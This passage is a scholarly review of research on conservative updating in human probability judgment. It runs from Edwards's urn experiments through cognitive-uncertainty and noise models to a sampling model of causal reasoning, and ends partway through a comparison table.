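The research began in the early 1960s at the University of Michigan, where the Air Force funded the psychologist Ward Edwards to study how people draw conclusions from unreliable information. In the first task, reported in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (Phillips, Hays and Edwards, 1966), participants saw dots on what they were told was the output of a radar system with twelve sectors. The dots came from one of four sources, such as an enemy attack or a meteor shower, and charts gave the probability that each source would put a dot in each sector. According to *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), participants consistently underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones, and nobody became nearly as certain as the dots justified.

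The charts held 48 probabilities, so the difficulty of the task might have been to blame. Edwards's group therefore looked for the simplest task they could find. They told five students that each of ten bags held 100 poker chips, either mostly red or mostly blue. The majority colour made up 70% of the chips in some rounds and 60% in others, and the students always knew the exact proportions and how many of the ten bags were of each type. The experimenter picked a bag and drew 20 chips, returning each to the bag before drawing the next. After every draw, the students revised their probability that the bag was mostly red. They did this for 24 sequences and never learned whether they were right.

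The simpler task reduced conservatism but did not remove it. When the correct probability was above .999, the students typically answered between .80 and .90. Edwards also calculated what mix of chips would have made the students' answers correct. With 70/30 bags, four of the five students answered as if the majority colour made up between 50% and 56% of the chips.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, then reported three experiments on what makes people more or less conservative. Like most researchers who study urn tasks, they called people conservative when their estimates changed too little from before the evidence (the prior) to after it (the posterior).

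Their first experiment varied the prior probabilities, the number of draws and how strongly a single chip favoured one bag over the other (how diagnostic it was). Neither the prior probabilities nor the number of draws affected conservatism. People were less conservative when each chip was less diagnostic.

The second experiment added payment for accuracy. People with money at stake learned more over the session and differed less from one another. After each of four 20-chip sequences, participants also found out which bag the chips had come from. Their answers were closer to Bayes' rule at the end of the fourth sequence than at the end of the first, but still not extreme enough.

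Edwards describes a payoff experiment by Phillips in which two paid groups were more accurate than an unpaid group, and a third paid group was less accurate. In one of the two more accurate groups, the payment rose linearly with the probability a person gave to the correct bag. Under this rule, people can expect to earn the most by answering 100% whenever one bag seems likelier. That group therefore had a reason to exaggerate, so their better scores are not good evidence of better judgment.

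The third experiment compared ways of answering. People gave less extreme answers as probabilities than as odds.

### Eight red chips and four blue

The best-known illustration comes from Edwards (1968) and is quoted in Benjamin's (2019) *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*. One urn contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other contains 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. When asked how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn, most people intuitively answer about 70% or 80%.

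Suppose we drew 1,000 samples of twelve chips from each urn, putting each chip back before drawing the next. About 231 samples from the mostly red urn would contain exactly eight reds, compared with about 8 from the mostly blue one. The probability that a sample with eight reds came from the mostly red urn is therefore 231/239, or 97%.

The calculation is quicker with the odds form of Bayes' rule. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red urn as from the other urn, so each red chip multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Four of the reds cancel the four blues, and the other four multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or 29.6. If the odds were even at the start, the probability of the mostly red urn is now .97.

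Only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips matters, so four reds in a row are exactly as convincing as 52 reds and 48 blues. Few people find this obvious, and it is important for explaining their answers.

### Measuring how much people update

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The economist David Grether introduced a version with two weights in 1980, and researchers now commonly estimate them by regression:

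log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has c = 1 and d = 1. A person with c below 1 treats the new evidence as weaker than it is, and a person with d below 1 gives too little weight to the prior odds, an error called base-rate neglect.

In Edwards's example the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and d drops out. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is ln 29.6 = 3.39. An answer of .75 means odds of 3 to 1, and ln 3 = 1.10, so the implied c is 1.10/3.39, or about .32. Answers of .70 and .80 imply c values of .25 and .41. Cleo, the hypothetical person in the common cause example whose odds doubled when they should have tripled, has a c of .63.

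These values of c make answers look more conservative than distances on the probability scale do. An answer of .75 is more than halfway from .50 to .97, but its c is only .32. The averages from the microbe experiment, which went about 50% to 70% of the way to the correct answer, are therefore not directly comparable with values of c.

Benjamin combined the results of 16 papers in which people saw a whole sample at once and judged which of two mirror-image urns it came from. The values of c come from the problems with even prior odds.

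| Weight | All experiments | Experiments with payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c, samples of all sizes | .20 | .38 |
| c, a single draw | .70 | .86 |
| d | .60 | .43 |

The gap between .20 and .70 is partly due to how the two figures were calculated. The .20 is the slope of a line through 147 problems, and such a slope is strongly influenced by a few problems with overwhelming evidence, where people fall furthest short of the Bayesian answer. The .70 is a simple average over 16 single-draw problems. The averages for samples of two to six chips vary between .52 and 1.06, without a clear trend.

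The trend is much clearer within individual studies. Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the sample size, and c was smaller for larger samples in all nine. This conflicts with Phillips and Edwards, who found that conservatism stayed constant as the draws accumulated.

A 1972 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gives an extreme case. They described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. Different groups of people judged the probability that a sample came from the deck with more *a*s.

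| Cards drawn | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 80% | 68% |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 94% | 70% |
| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | 99.9999% | 70% |

People seem to have looked at the proportion of *a*s, which is two thirds in every row, and ignored how many cards there were. In most experiments, people don't ignore sample size this completely. Benjamin estimated separate weights for the proportion and the sample size, and found .85 for the proportion and .41 for the sample size. Both would be 1 if people followed Bayes' rule.

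Conservatism also depends on the composition of the urns. Phillips and Edwards found smaller values of c when the urns differed more, and so did nearly every other study that varied their composition. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, c is about .2 lower for 80/20 urns than for 60/40 urns. When the two urns are nearly alike and a draw provides almost no evidence, people can overreact to it.

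When people see the draws one at a time and answer after each, their previous answer gives the prior odds for the next draw. Across the eight papers that estimated both weights in this situation, c averaged .53 and d averaged .88, although c ranged from .25 to 1.23.

As with causal networks, averages can hide differences between participants. Several studies found that between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer after a new draw. One researcher concluded that these non-responses accounted for the low c in his data. Other researchers removed them and still found that people updated too little.

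### Do people misjudge the evidence?

By the end of the 1960s, psychologists had three main explanations for conservatism, and Benjamin still considers them the leading candidates. People might misjudge how informative the chips are (misperception), judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly (misaggregation), or reach the right conclusion but hesitate to report an extreme number (response bias).

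Misperception fits Edwards's finding that people answer as though the bags were closer to 50/50 than they are. Someone who answers .75 in his example is treating each chip as if it came from a 57/43 bag. They might not believe the experimenter's description of the bag, or they might believe it but misjudge what samples such a bag tends to produce.

Cameron Peterson, Wesley Du Charme and Edwards tested those intuitions in 1968. They gave 24 undergraduates samples of three, five and eight draws and asked for the usual probabilities. In another stage, the students estimated how often each possible sample would come up for a given composition. These estimates were nearly right for samples of three but too flat for samples of five and eight, meaning that the students overestimated how often unlikely samples occur.

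Benjamin explains that dividing a student's estimate for one urn by the estimate for the other gives the likelihood ratio that the student seems to believe in. These ratios almost matched the odds that the students gave when they judged the urns. In Edwards's example, a student might think that eight reds and four blues come up 15% of the time from the mostly red urn and 5% of the time from the other. Given those beliefs, the student would be right to answer that the probability of the mostly red urn is .75. Gloria Wheeler and Lee Roy Beach found a similar match in the same year with 17 participants who bet on urns.

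Edwards was not convinced, and *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) repeats his objection. To estimate how often eight draws will produce six reds, a person has to combine the eight draws. The students might have understood a single chip perfectly but made the same mistake in combining chips in both parts of the experiment.

A single draw should show whether mistaken beliefs about samples fully explain conservatism, because there are no multiple draws to combine. If people know that 70% of the chips are red, they presumably believe that one draw has a 70% chance of being red. Benjamin knows of no experiment that tested this, but thinks it implausible that people would give any other answer. Mistaken beliefs about samples would then produce no conservatism after one draw, yet the average c for one draw is .70. Such beliefs may explain much of the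 shortfall in large samples, including people's reliance on proportions, but they probably don't explain all of it.

### Do they combine it badly?

The main evidence for misaggregation comes from experiments that split the work between people and a computer. People judged how strongly each item of evidence favoured one hypothesis over another, and the computer multiplied these likelihood ratios. Du Charme lists several such studies, in settings from military intelligence to medical diagnosis. The computer's conclusions were closer to optimal than the ones people reached when they combined the evidence themselves. Edwards wanted to build military systems that worked this way, in which experts would judge each report and a computer would combine their judgments.

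If people's likelihood ratios are correct, they must be combining them incorrectly. But Benjamin points out that people may have been unsure of the ratios they gave, which would make a cautious conclusion reasonable. The computer also treated the items as independent given each hypothesis, and the researchers rarely asked whether participants did the same.

Some results don't fit misaggregation well. In the radar task, Edwards found about as much conservatism when people could keep their previous answer and add one new dot as when they had to start over with a whole new set, even though adding one dot should have been easier.

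The single-draw results are also harder to interpret than they seem. Benjamin counts them in favour of the view that people give evidence too little weight when they combine it with their prior beliefs. But as Du Charme remarks, when the prior odds are 1 to 1, people only need to multiply the first likelihood ratio by one, and it is hard to see why anyone would find that difficult.

### Or do they avoid extreme answers?

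Du Charme thought that people might process the evidence well but avoid large numbers when they reported odds. To test this, he used evidence that could be very strong. He told 26 students that he had drawn a chip from a bag to choose between the men and the women of the United States, and he showed them up to seven heights from the chosen group. The average height was 68.2 inches for men and 63.0 for women. After each height, the students gave odds on which group he had chosen, using a scale that went up to a million to one.

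Participants' answers were close to Bayes' rule when the correct odds were no more extreme than about 10 to 1, and conservative beyond that. This held whether the evidence was one height or several. After one mildly informative height, the correct odds were 3.4 to 1 and the median answer was about 3 to 1. After another height, which must have been about 6 feet 5 inches, the correct odds were about 7,700 to 1 and the median answer was 40 to 1.

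This is hard to explain by misaggregation, since people combined several heights well when the total evidence was modest and handled a single height badly when it was extreme. A second experiment, with 29 students, used the lengths of fish from two imaginary species and found much the same curve, whether the species differed a little or a lot.

However, the students were willing to give large odds when they started from large odds. In another part of the first experiment, Du Charme changed the number of red and blue chips in the bag so that the odds started at up to 100 to 1. Students who started at 100 to 1 updated well until they reached nearly 1,000 to 1, which they would hardly have approached from an even start. They seemed reluctant to move more than a factor of ten or so from their starting odds. Du Charme leaned towards calling this a bias in how people use odds, but admitted that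 his data also fit a limit on how much evidence people can take in.

Changing the way people answer is another test of response bias. Edwards reports an experiment in which 15 students judged 70/30 bags. Five divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, five stated odds aloud, and five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. Odds have no upper limit, so people who avoid the end of a scale should be less conservative when they use them. The students who used odds were less conservative, but only slightly. Students answered as if the bags were 55/45 with washers, 56/44 with spoken odds and 57/43 with the pointer. Individual students differed far more than the groups did, with values equivalent to a c between about .15 and .76.

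A 1975 training study gives response bias more support. Michael Donnell and Du Charme told people the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when given a new kind of problem that untrained people usually get right, they gave answers that were too extreme. They had apparently learned to use bigger numbers without getting better at drawing inferences.

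The best evidence that response bias can't be the whole explanation comes from problems with the same correct answer. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Tversky used mirror-image 60/40 odds and showed people samples with 3 *a*s out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. The *a*s outnumber the *b*s by three in every sample, so the correct answer is .77 for all four. People who only shrink the correct answer towards the middle would shrink it equally in all four cases, but Benjamin notes that the median answers were less extreme for the larger samples.

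He concludes that there is evidence for all three explanations, and that experiments to separate them should be a priority. The evidence at least suggests that mistaken ideas about samples are most plausible as an explanation when there are many draws, and reluctance to give extreme answers when the correct odds are very high. Neither condition is typical of experiments on causal networks, where people usually have one or two clues and the correct odds are seldom much above 10 to 1.

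### An urn as a common cause

Drawing two chips from an urn has the same mathematical form as a common cause with two effects. The type of urn corresponds to the hidden cause Y, and the chips correspond to the effects X and Z. Rottman and Hastie's common cause network is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose between an urn with 75% red chips and one with 25%. Drawing one red chip raises the probability of the mostly red urn to .75, and drawing two raises it to .90, the same probabilities that one or two high effects give for Y being high. Each chip is returned before the next draw, so the draws are independent given the urn, just as the Markov condition requires the two effects to be independent given Y.

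Ambuehl and colleagues describe the same structure in other fields. Several financial indicators or expert assessments can reflect one state of the economy, and perception researchers study how people combine several sensory signals from one source.

Because the two problems match, we can use the urn results to predict how conservative people will be about a common cause. The average c is .70 for one draw and .73 for two. With these values, people would answer .68 and .83 in Rottman and Hastie's network, where the correct answers are .75 and .90.

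The microbe experiment allows a rough check. The correct answers were .83 with one feature known and .95 with two. Assuming each feature was present half the time, the urn results predict answers of .75 and .90, but Derringer and Rottman's participants averaged .70 and .77. Conservatism of the kind found with urns would therefore account for more than half of the shortfall with one feature, but less than a third with two.

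It isn't surprising that some of the gap remains, because the microbe participants had to learn the probabilities from a few dozen examples, while people in an urn task can read them off the label. The reluctance that Du Charme found would not explain what remains, at least in the form he found it. A probability of .83 is odds of about 5 to 1, and his students were nearly Bayesian up to 10 to 1, though they answered on a different scale.

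### Where the analogy fails

In an urn task, people reason diagnostically, from the chips to the urn. The predictive question would be how likely a mostly red urn is to produce a red chip, but researchers rarely ask it because they have already told participants the answer. Predictive questions are common in research on causal networks, and people's answers to them can also be too weak. When participants in the microbe experiment knew the middle feature and predicted one of the others, they averaged .73 instead of .83. Poor combination of evidence is unlikely to explain this gap, because they had only one known feature to use and one probability to recall.

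Participants can also be less sure that the evidence is independent in a causal story. They can see that returning a chip to the urn makes the next draw independent, but when they read about two effects of one cause, they have to take the experimenter's word for it. A proof in *The importance of being conservative* shows that people who overlook dependence between items of evidence are likely to end up with odds that are too extreme. The same is true of people who treat unreliable evidence as reliable, and the article argues that both problems are very common outside the laboratory.

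In the 75/25 example, if Z merely copies X, two high effects provide no more evidence than one, so the correct answer is .75 instead of .90. If the effects are independent but each reading is wrong one time in ten, the answer is about .84. An answer of .84, which would be a mistake about the urn, could therefore be a sensible response to a story about serotonin and dopamine.

People tend to make opposite mistakes about independence with coin flips and with effects that share a common cause. With coin flips, the usual error is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. In a German survey that Benjamin cites, people estimated the chance of heads after a sequence of flips that ended in three heads, and 21% put it below one half while only 9% put it above. With a common cause, people who know the state of the cause usually think that one effect makes the other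 more likely.

Conservative updating cannot produce this error, whatever the value of c. If the Markov condition makes a variable irrelevant, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Multiplying zero by any c gives zero, so a person with a low c should ignore the variable just as a Bayesian would.

Common effect networks are even further from the standard urn task, which has one hidden urn and several draws. A common effect would be more like a single chip whose colour depends on two urns. Someone who updates too little should still explain away, lowering their estimate of one cause on learning that the other was present, but by less than they ought to. Rottman and Hastie's student participants raised their estimate instead. The regression would produce that result only if c were negative.

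## The view that doubt about one's own answer pulls it to the middle

People are also conservative when they judge which urn a sample came from, so the reason may have little to do with causes. In both tasks, people have to estimate a probability that most of them can't work out exactly, and someone who is unsure of their answer may stay near the middle of the scale. On this view, people's causal inferences are weak for the same reason as their answers to other hard questions about probability.

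Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, develop this idea into a model and test it. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt that their own answer is correct, not uncertainty about the event. Nobody knows how a coin will land, but most people are sure that the probability of heads is 50%. Conversely, someone can be confident that a common cause is present when both of its effects are, but not know whether the probability is .80 or .95.

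*Cognitive uncertainty*, a shorter article by Enke and Graeber for general readers, gives an example from 2011. Intelligence officers gave President Barack Obama estimates of between 30% and 95% for the chance that a compound in Pakistan was sheltering Osama bin Laden. Obama replied that the chance was 50:50. Enke and Graeber interpret this as a way of saying "I don't know".

### A rough calculation and a default

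In the model, people can't find the correct answer directly. They make a rough mental calculation, which is right on average but varies from one attempt to the next. They also have a default, which is the answer they would give without thinking about the problem. Their stated answer is a weighted average of the two:

stated answer = λ × calculated answer + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the calculation becomes less reliable. Moving a rough answer towards the middle reduces the expected error if extreme answers are seldom correct, because a rough calculation that gives .97 is then more likely to be too high than too low.

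*Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight, λ, as the variance of the answers that seemed plausible beforehand, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the calculation's errors. If the standard deviation is 20 points for plausible answers and 10 points for the calculation's errors, λ is 400/(400 + 100), or .8. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 20 points, λ is .5.

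With a correct answer of .90 and a default of .50, the average stated answers are then:

- λ = .8: .8 × .90 + .2 × .50 = .82
- λ = .5: .5 × .90 + .5 × .50 = .70

Low probabilities move up in the same way, so a correct answer of .10 becomes .18 or .30. A correct answer of .50 doesn't move. Differences between answers shrink. With λ at .5, correct answers of .75 and .90 become .625 and .70, so they are both conservative and attenuated.

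Answers pulled to the middle aren't necessarily conservative in the sense of updating too little. Someone who starts at 10% and should move to 30% will move too far, to 40%, if λ is .5. Enke and colleagues note that attenuation is compatible with both underreaction and overreaction to new information.

### Measuring doubt

Enke and Graeber's main experiment on beliefs was an urn task with 500 online participants. A computer chose one of two bags of red and blue balls and showed the participant one, three or five draws from it. Participants knew what was in each bag and how likely the computer was to choose it. They stated the probability that the computer had chosen bag A, and a more accurate answer gave them a better chance of winning $10.

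On the next screen, participants said how certain they were that the optimal guess was within one percentage point of their own. The instructions had explained that the optimal guess was the one that follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who was 60% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 40%.

Participants reported some doubt about 93% of their answers. Enke and Graeber didn't pay participants to report doubt accurately, so they checked whether the reports were informative. When the same problem came up twice, people reported similar doubt both times (a correlation of .68). They also changed their answers more on problems where they reported more doubt, but this correlation was weaker (.30).

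Answers varied less with the correct answer when people doubted them more. A rise of 10 points in the correct answer raised the average answer by 7.1 points among people with no doubt, but by only about 5 points at a cognitive uncertainty of 50%. For a problem with a correct answer of 90%, the regression implies average answers of 83% with no doubt and 70% at a cognitive uncertainty of 50%, close to the two worked examples above.

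As doubt rose from none to 50%, the weights in Grether's regression also fell, from .37 to about .27 for the evidence (c) and from .69 to .43 for the prior odds (d). But even people who said they were certain had a c of .37, which is already very conservative. Doubt therefore helps predict who will be more conservative and on which problems, but most of the shortfall in c was there without it.

Enke and Graeber could reply that people often don't know how rough their calculations are. If so, rough calculation explains the shortfall, and doubt is only an imperfect sign of how rough the calculation was. Enke and Graeber leave open whether doubt itself changes people's answers or only accompanies the errors that change them.

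The model can also explain why, in urn tasks, people give less extreme answers to larger samples even when the correct answer is the same. This result seemed to count against any simple shrinking of the correct answer. But Enke and Graeber found that doubt also rises with sample size. For example, two blue balls and one red are exactly as strong evidence as a single blue ball, but people are less sure of their answer. If λ is lower for the larger sample, the answer should be closer to the middle.

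### Making the problems harder

People who doubt their answers more may also differ in other ways, so Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder. After six ordinary problems, some participants got six with arithmetic expressions in place of numbers, such as (7×6/2 − 11)% for 10%. Cognitive uncertainty was 48% higher on these problems, and the answers were closer to 50%.

An earlier experiment with 700 participants made the contents of the bags uncertain. For instance, instead of 70 red balls, a bag would have anywhere from 60 to 80, with each number equally likely. Since the two bags were equally likely at the start, this didn't change the correct answer. Cognitive uncertainty rose by 33%, and the answers again moved towards 50%.

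These results are the best evidence for the view, because the added difficulty must have caused the extra compression. But both changes made the calculation harder as well as making people less sure of it, so the results can't separate the effects of error from those of doubt.

Enke and Graeber also estimated the default from the answers and found it was .52 in both experiments. They increased the number of possible states from two to ten to see whether the default would fall, but the results were mixed.

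### From urns to wages and taxes

Ambuehl and colleagues link weak causal inferences to conservative updating, citing Benjamin's review and the 2024 version of *Behavioral Attenuation*, by Enke, Graeber, Ryan Oprea and Jeffrey Yang (listed as "Enke et al., 2024"). *Behavioral Attenuation* contains no experiments on causal networks, but it is relevant because it finds the same pattern in many other tasks.

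In the 2025 version, Enke and colleagues report 31 experiments with about 8,200 participants. Each experiment varied one quantity that ought to affect people's decisions, usually over eleven rounds. For example, participants chose how many tasks to complete at different wages, chose how much to save at different interest rates, or estimated how much tax someone owed on different incomes. After each decision, they said how certain they were that it was the best one.

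In 28 of the 30 main experiments, people responded less to the quantity when they had more doubt. This relation was statistically significant in 26 of the 28, though in two of those only at the 10% level. On average, people's responses were a third weaker when their doubt was 50% than when they had none.

Eight of the experiments had objectively correct answers, and people responded too weakly in all eight. One was an urn task with two equally likely bags and a single report about which one the computer had chosen. Participants knew how accurate the report was, and the correct answer equaled that accuracy, so if the report was 75% accurate, the correct answer was 75%. Enke and colleagues found that increasing the incentives tenfold in five experiments, including this one, made no meaningful difference.

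Much of the effect comes from how one person's doubt varies between answers, not only from some people being worse at such problems than others. When Enke and colleagues used each person's average doubt instead of their doubt about each decision, the reduction in responses dropped from 33% to about 9%. This matters for causal networks because the same person typically answers both easy and hard questions.

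The effect also weakens where the problem is easy. In the urn task, a report that is 100% accurate gives the answer, and one that is 50% accurate gives no information. People had little doubt in either case, and their answers were more sensitive to accuracy near these two points than between them.

### Random error can look the same

Average answers can move towards the middle even if nobody has a default answer. Suppose the correct answer is 90%. A third of people answer correctly, a third answer 20 points too low, and a third would answer 20 points too high but can't go above 100%. Their answers are 90%, 70% and 100%, which average 87%. If instead four people in five answer correctly and the fifth picks a number from 0 to 100 at random, the expected average is 82%.

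| Correct answer | Average with errors of 20 points | Average with one in five guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 87% | 82% |
| 100% | 93% | 90% |

The errors of 20 points matter only near the end of the scale. Guessing affects every answer except 50%, and it changes the average in the same way as a λ of .8 with a default of .50. Enke and Graeber acknowledge this and accept both interpretations of their formula.

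Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can make the same answers look conservative or overconfident, depending on how researchers group them. Suppose correct answers of 50%, 70% and 90% are equally common, and people make the 20-point errors described above. Questions whose correct answer is 90% get an average answer of 87%, which looks conservative. But half of the people who answer 90% are answering a question whose correct answer is 70%. The average correct answer for everyone who answers 90% is therefore 80%, which makes them look overconfident. Research on causal networks groups answers by question, which makes random error look like conservatism.

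Fintan Costello and Paul Watts attribute the error to memory. In their theory, called probability theory plus noise, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many contain the event, but they occasionally misread a case. Suppose the event occurred in 90 of 100 cases and people misread one case in ten. On average, they will miss 9 of the 90 and wrongly count 1 of the other 10, so they will count 82. If *m* is the probability of misreading a case, the average estimate is (1 − 2*m*) × the correct answer + *m*. This is Enke and Graeber's formula with a default of .50 and λ equal to 1 − 2*m*.

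Since the averages can be identical, researchers need to look at how individual answers are distributed. The median answer is still correct if a minority of people guess and the rest are correct, or if errors are equally common in both directions. But in Enke and Graeber's experiment, the median answer of the more doubtful half was clearly too close to 50%, and medians were also conservative in several of the older urn studies. Guessing or slips in reporting can't explain this unless they affect at least half of the answers, and more often in one direction than the other. Misread memories can explain it because they affect the estimate of everyone who relies on them.

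The question is more open for causal networks, because answers in the microbe experiment were so scattered that their averages could reflect either a general pull towards the middle or a minority of wild answers.

### The wording of the question

If random error contributes to the shortfall, the size of the shortfall should depend on anything that makes answers more scattered. The format of the question may do this. Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, showed 73 American adults the results of imaginary experiments on a protein and a gene. Participants saw 16 strands of DNA that had been exposed to the protein and 16 that had not, so they didn't need to remember the evidence. They judged how likely it was that the protein was responsible for the change in the gene's state, how strong the relationship was, and how many of 100 genes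 would change state if exposed.

The type of question affected both the average answer and how much people disagreed. The averages should differ somewhat, because the three questions were about different quantities. Everyone also answered them in the same order, which may have mattered. The difference in disagreement is more relevant here, because it means that one format can produce noisier answers than another when the evidence is identical.

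In a second study, Shou and Smithson found that answers could be significantly lower and more varied when people predicted an effect from its cause than when they diagnosed a cause from its effect. Random error would produce both differences if the correct answers were high, because more scatter would lower the average further. But people's predictions might also be lower and more varied because they think of different things that could stop the cause from working. A lower average in one direction therefore does not by itself show that people reason worse in that direction.

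Shou and Smithson compared 16 versions of recent models of causal judgment and found that the type of question substantially affected how well each one fitted people's answers, and also affected which theory fitted best. This is a problem when comparing the size of the shortfall across experiments with different response scales. The response scale also mattered in the urn tasks, where people were less conservative when they answered in odds.

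### What the view predicts for causal networks

If doubt or error pulls answers towards the middle, people should give weaker answers to harder questions in any causal structure. The arrows should matter only if they make a question harder. A chain and a common cause network with the same probabilities should produce similar shortfalls, and so should inferences with and against the arrows. Rottman and Hastie's results fit this fairly well, since their students did about equally well in both directions along the chain. The students' answers were also especially close to 50% on conflict questions, which seem harder.

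This view needs a definition of "harder" that doesn't depend on people's answers. Enke and Graeber say that they have no general theory of what makes a problem complex, and without one, a question may be called hard just because people gave weak answers to it. Some questions that look easy also get weak answers. In the common effect network, a high effect and one low cause make it certain that the other cause is high, much as a fully accurate report makes the answer certain in the urn task. But the students' average answer was .69 instead of 1.

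The main objection to this view comes from Markov violations. In the chain, the correct probability that X is high is .75 when Y is high, whatever the state of Z, but the students answered .78 when Z was high and .59 when it was low. The correct answer and the default are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same stated answer unless λ changes.

Defenders of the view can reply that λ does change. A low Z seems to conflict with a high Y, and this may make people less sure even though the conflict is irrelevant. If doubt lowered λ from 1 to .36, the answer would fall from .75 to .59, which would account for nearly all of the difference. Researchers can use confidence ratings to test whether people do feel less sure on these questions.

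Enke and colleagues don't make this argument themselves. They write that they have "nothing to say" about findings that people are too sensitive to things that hardly matter. In one of their experiments, they varied a quantity that shouldn't affect a fully rational participant's decisions, and participants' doubt didn't significantly predict how much they responded to it.

The reply also can't explain every violation. When Rottman and Hastie used amounts instead of "high" and "low", students thought that one cause was above average when the other was, even though the causes were independent and the effect was unknown. The correct estimate was the average, 50, which is also the middle of the scale. If the default is also 50, every value of λ gives 50, not the higher estimates that students gave.

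A better reply, at least for some of the errors, is that students may misread their memories. Suppose they recall the 32 people they saw but misread each substance one time in ten. Some of the people they remember as having a high Y really had a low one, especially those with a low Z. Among the remembered cases, Z therefore helps predict X. In the chain and the common cause network, the estimates of X would be .68 with a high Z and .62 with a low Z, so random error alone would produce a Markov violation of 6 points. But the students' violations were two to three times as large, and their answers with a high Z weren't too low.

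The same assumption gives the following estimates of one cause in the common effect network when the effect is high.

| The other cause, Z | Correct answer | With one misreading in ten | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | .73 | .69 |
| Unknown | .71 | .63 | .59 |
| High | .60 | .58 | .70 |

Random error predicts answers close to the students' in the first two rows, including the one where the correct answer should have been obvious. It fails in the third, where the students' answers were further from 50% than the correct answer. Enke and Graeber's formula also fails there if the default is 50%, because λ would have to be 2.

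The formula could still work with a different default. Enke and Graeber speculate that strong intuitions and associations in memory shape people's first reaction to a problem, and that people with more doubt adjust less from it. If seeing a high Y and a high Z suggests a first answer of .80 for X, a λ of .5 gives the .70 that the students answered. But then the association between the variables explains the error, and doubt only determines how much of it remains. This version also suggests that people in a hurry should rely more on their first reaction and make larger errors, but according to Ambuehl and colleagues, time pressure doesn't seem to cause Markov violations or failures to explain away.

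## The view that people estimate by imagining a few cases

In *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020), Davis and Rehder propose that people estimate a probability by imagining a few states of the causal network, each made by changing one variable in the previous state. People start from a state in which all the variables go together and stop before they have imagined enough of the others. This model, called the mutation sampler, attributes both Markov violations and failures to explain away to a single process, whereas doubt and random error don't fully explain either.

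### One run, step by step

Suppose someone has learned the common cause network behind the 32 cases, in which Y raises both X and Z. They are equally likely to begin by imagining X, Y and Z all high or all low. Davis and Rehder call these the prototype states. Both fit every arrow in the network, since neither has a cause without its effects or an effect without its cause. People can see this without considering the strength or direction of the links, which Davis and Rehder think is why these states come to mind first.

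The person then picks a variable at random and considers changing it. If the new state is at least as probable as the current one, they move to it. Otherwise, they move with a probability equal to the new state's probability divided by the current state's. For example, 9 of the 32 cases have all three variables high and 3 have only Y and Z high, so a person considering a move from the first state to the second would make it a third of the time. If they don't move, they count the current state again. Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm.

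The table shows a run of six states, including the starting state. The person makes the change if the ratio is larger than a random number between 0 and 1.

| Variables now high | Change considered | Ratio | Random number | Variables high next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Lower Y | 1/9 = .11 | .64 | X, Y, Z |
| X, Y, Z | Lower Z | 3/9 = .33 | .21 | X, Y |
| X, Y | Lower X | 1/3 = .33 | .58 | X, Y |
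| X, Y | Raise Z | 9/3 = 3 | Not needed | X, Y, Z |
| X, Y, Z | Lower X | 3/9 = .33 | .15 | Y, Z |

The person has counted the state with all three high three times, the state with only X and Y high twice, and the state with only Y and Z high once. They answer with the relative frequency among the states that match the question. In the model people make a new run for each question, but this run shows how different the answers can be:

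- For P(X | Y, Z), X is high in three of the four matching states, so the answer is 75%, which is correct.
- For P(X | Y, not Z), X is high in both matching states, so the answer is 100%. The correct answer is 75%.
- For P(X | not Y), no state matches, so the answer is 50%. The correct answer is 25%.

To compare two states that differ only in Z, the person needs only the probability of Z given Y, not the probabilities of all eight states. When Y is high, Z is low with probability .25 and high with probability .75, which gives the same ratio of one third as the counts of 3 and 9.

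A long enough run gives the correct answer from any starting state. Suppose the person already imagines states in the correct proportions, with all three high 9 times for every 3 times that only Y and Z are high. From either state, they are equally likely to consider changing to the other, so they consider 9 moves in one direction for every 3 in the other. They accept a third of the 9 and all of the 3, so 3 moves go each way and the proportions stay the same. This holds for every pair of neighbouring states. A run that starts elsewhere gradually approaches these proportions, and the starting state matters less as the run gets longer.

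### What short runs get wrong

The two prototype states make up 18 of the 32 cases, or 56%. On average, they make up 74% of the count in a run of four states and 62% in a run of 12.

The effect on people's average answers depends on how we average them. Davis and Rehder add up the expected visits to each state over all possible runs and calculate one answer from the totals. But they also claim that each person makes a single run for each question. If so, we should calculate an answer for each run, including runs where the answer defaults to 50%, and then average those answers. The table gives both results for runs of four states in Rottman and Hastie's networks.

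| Network | Question | Correct | From pooled visits | Average of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | X, given Y and Z high | .75 | .87 | .69 |
| Common cause | X, given Y high and Z low | .75 | .75 | .56 |
| Common cause | Y, given X and Z high | .90 | .95 | .73 |
| Common effect | X, given Y high and Z low | 1.00 | 1.00 | .63 |
| Common effect | X, given Y high | .71 | .81 | .67 |
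| Common effect | X, given Y and Z high | .60 | .76 | .65 |

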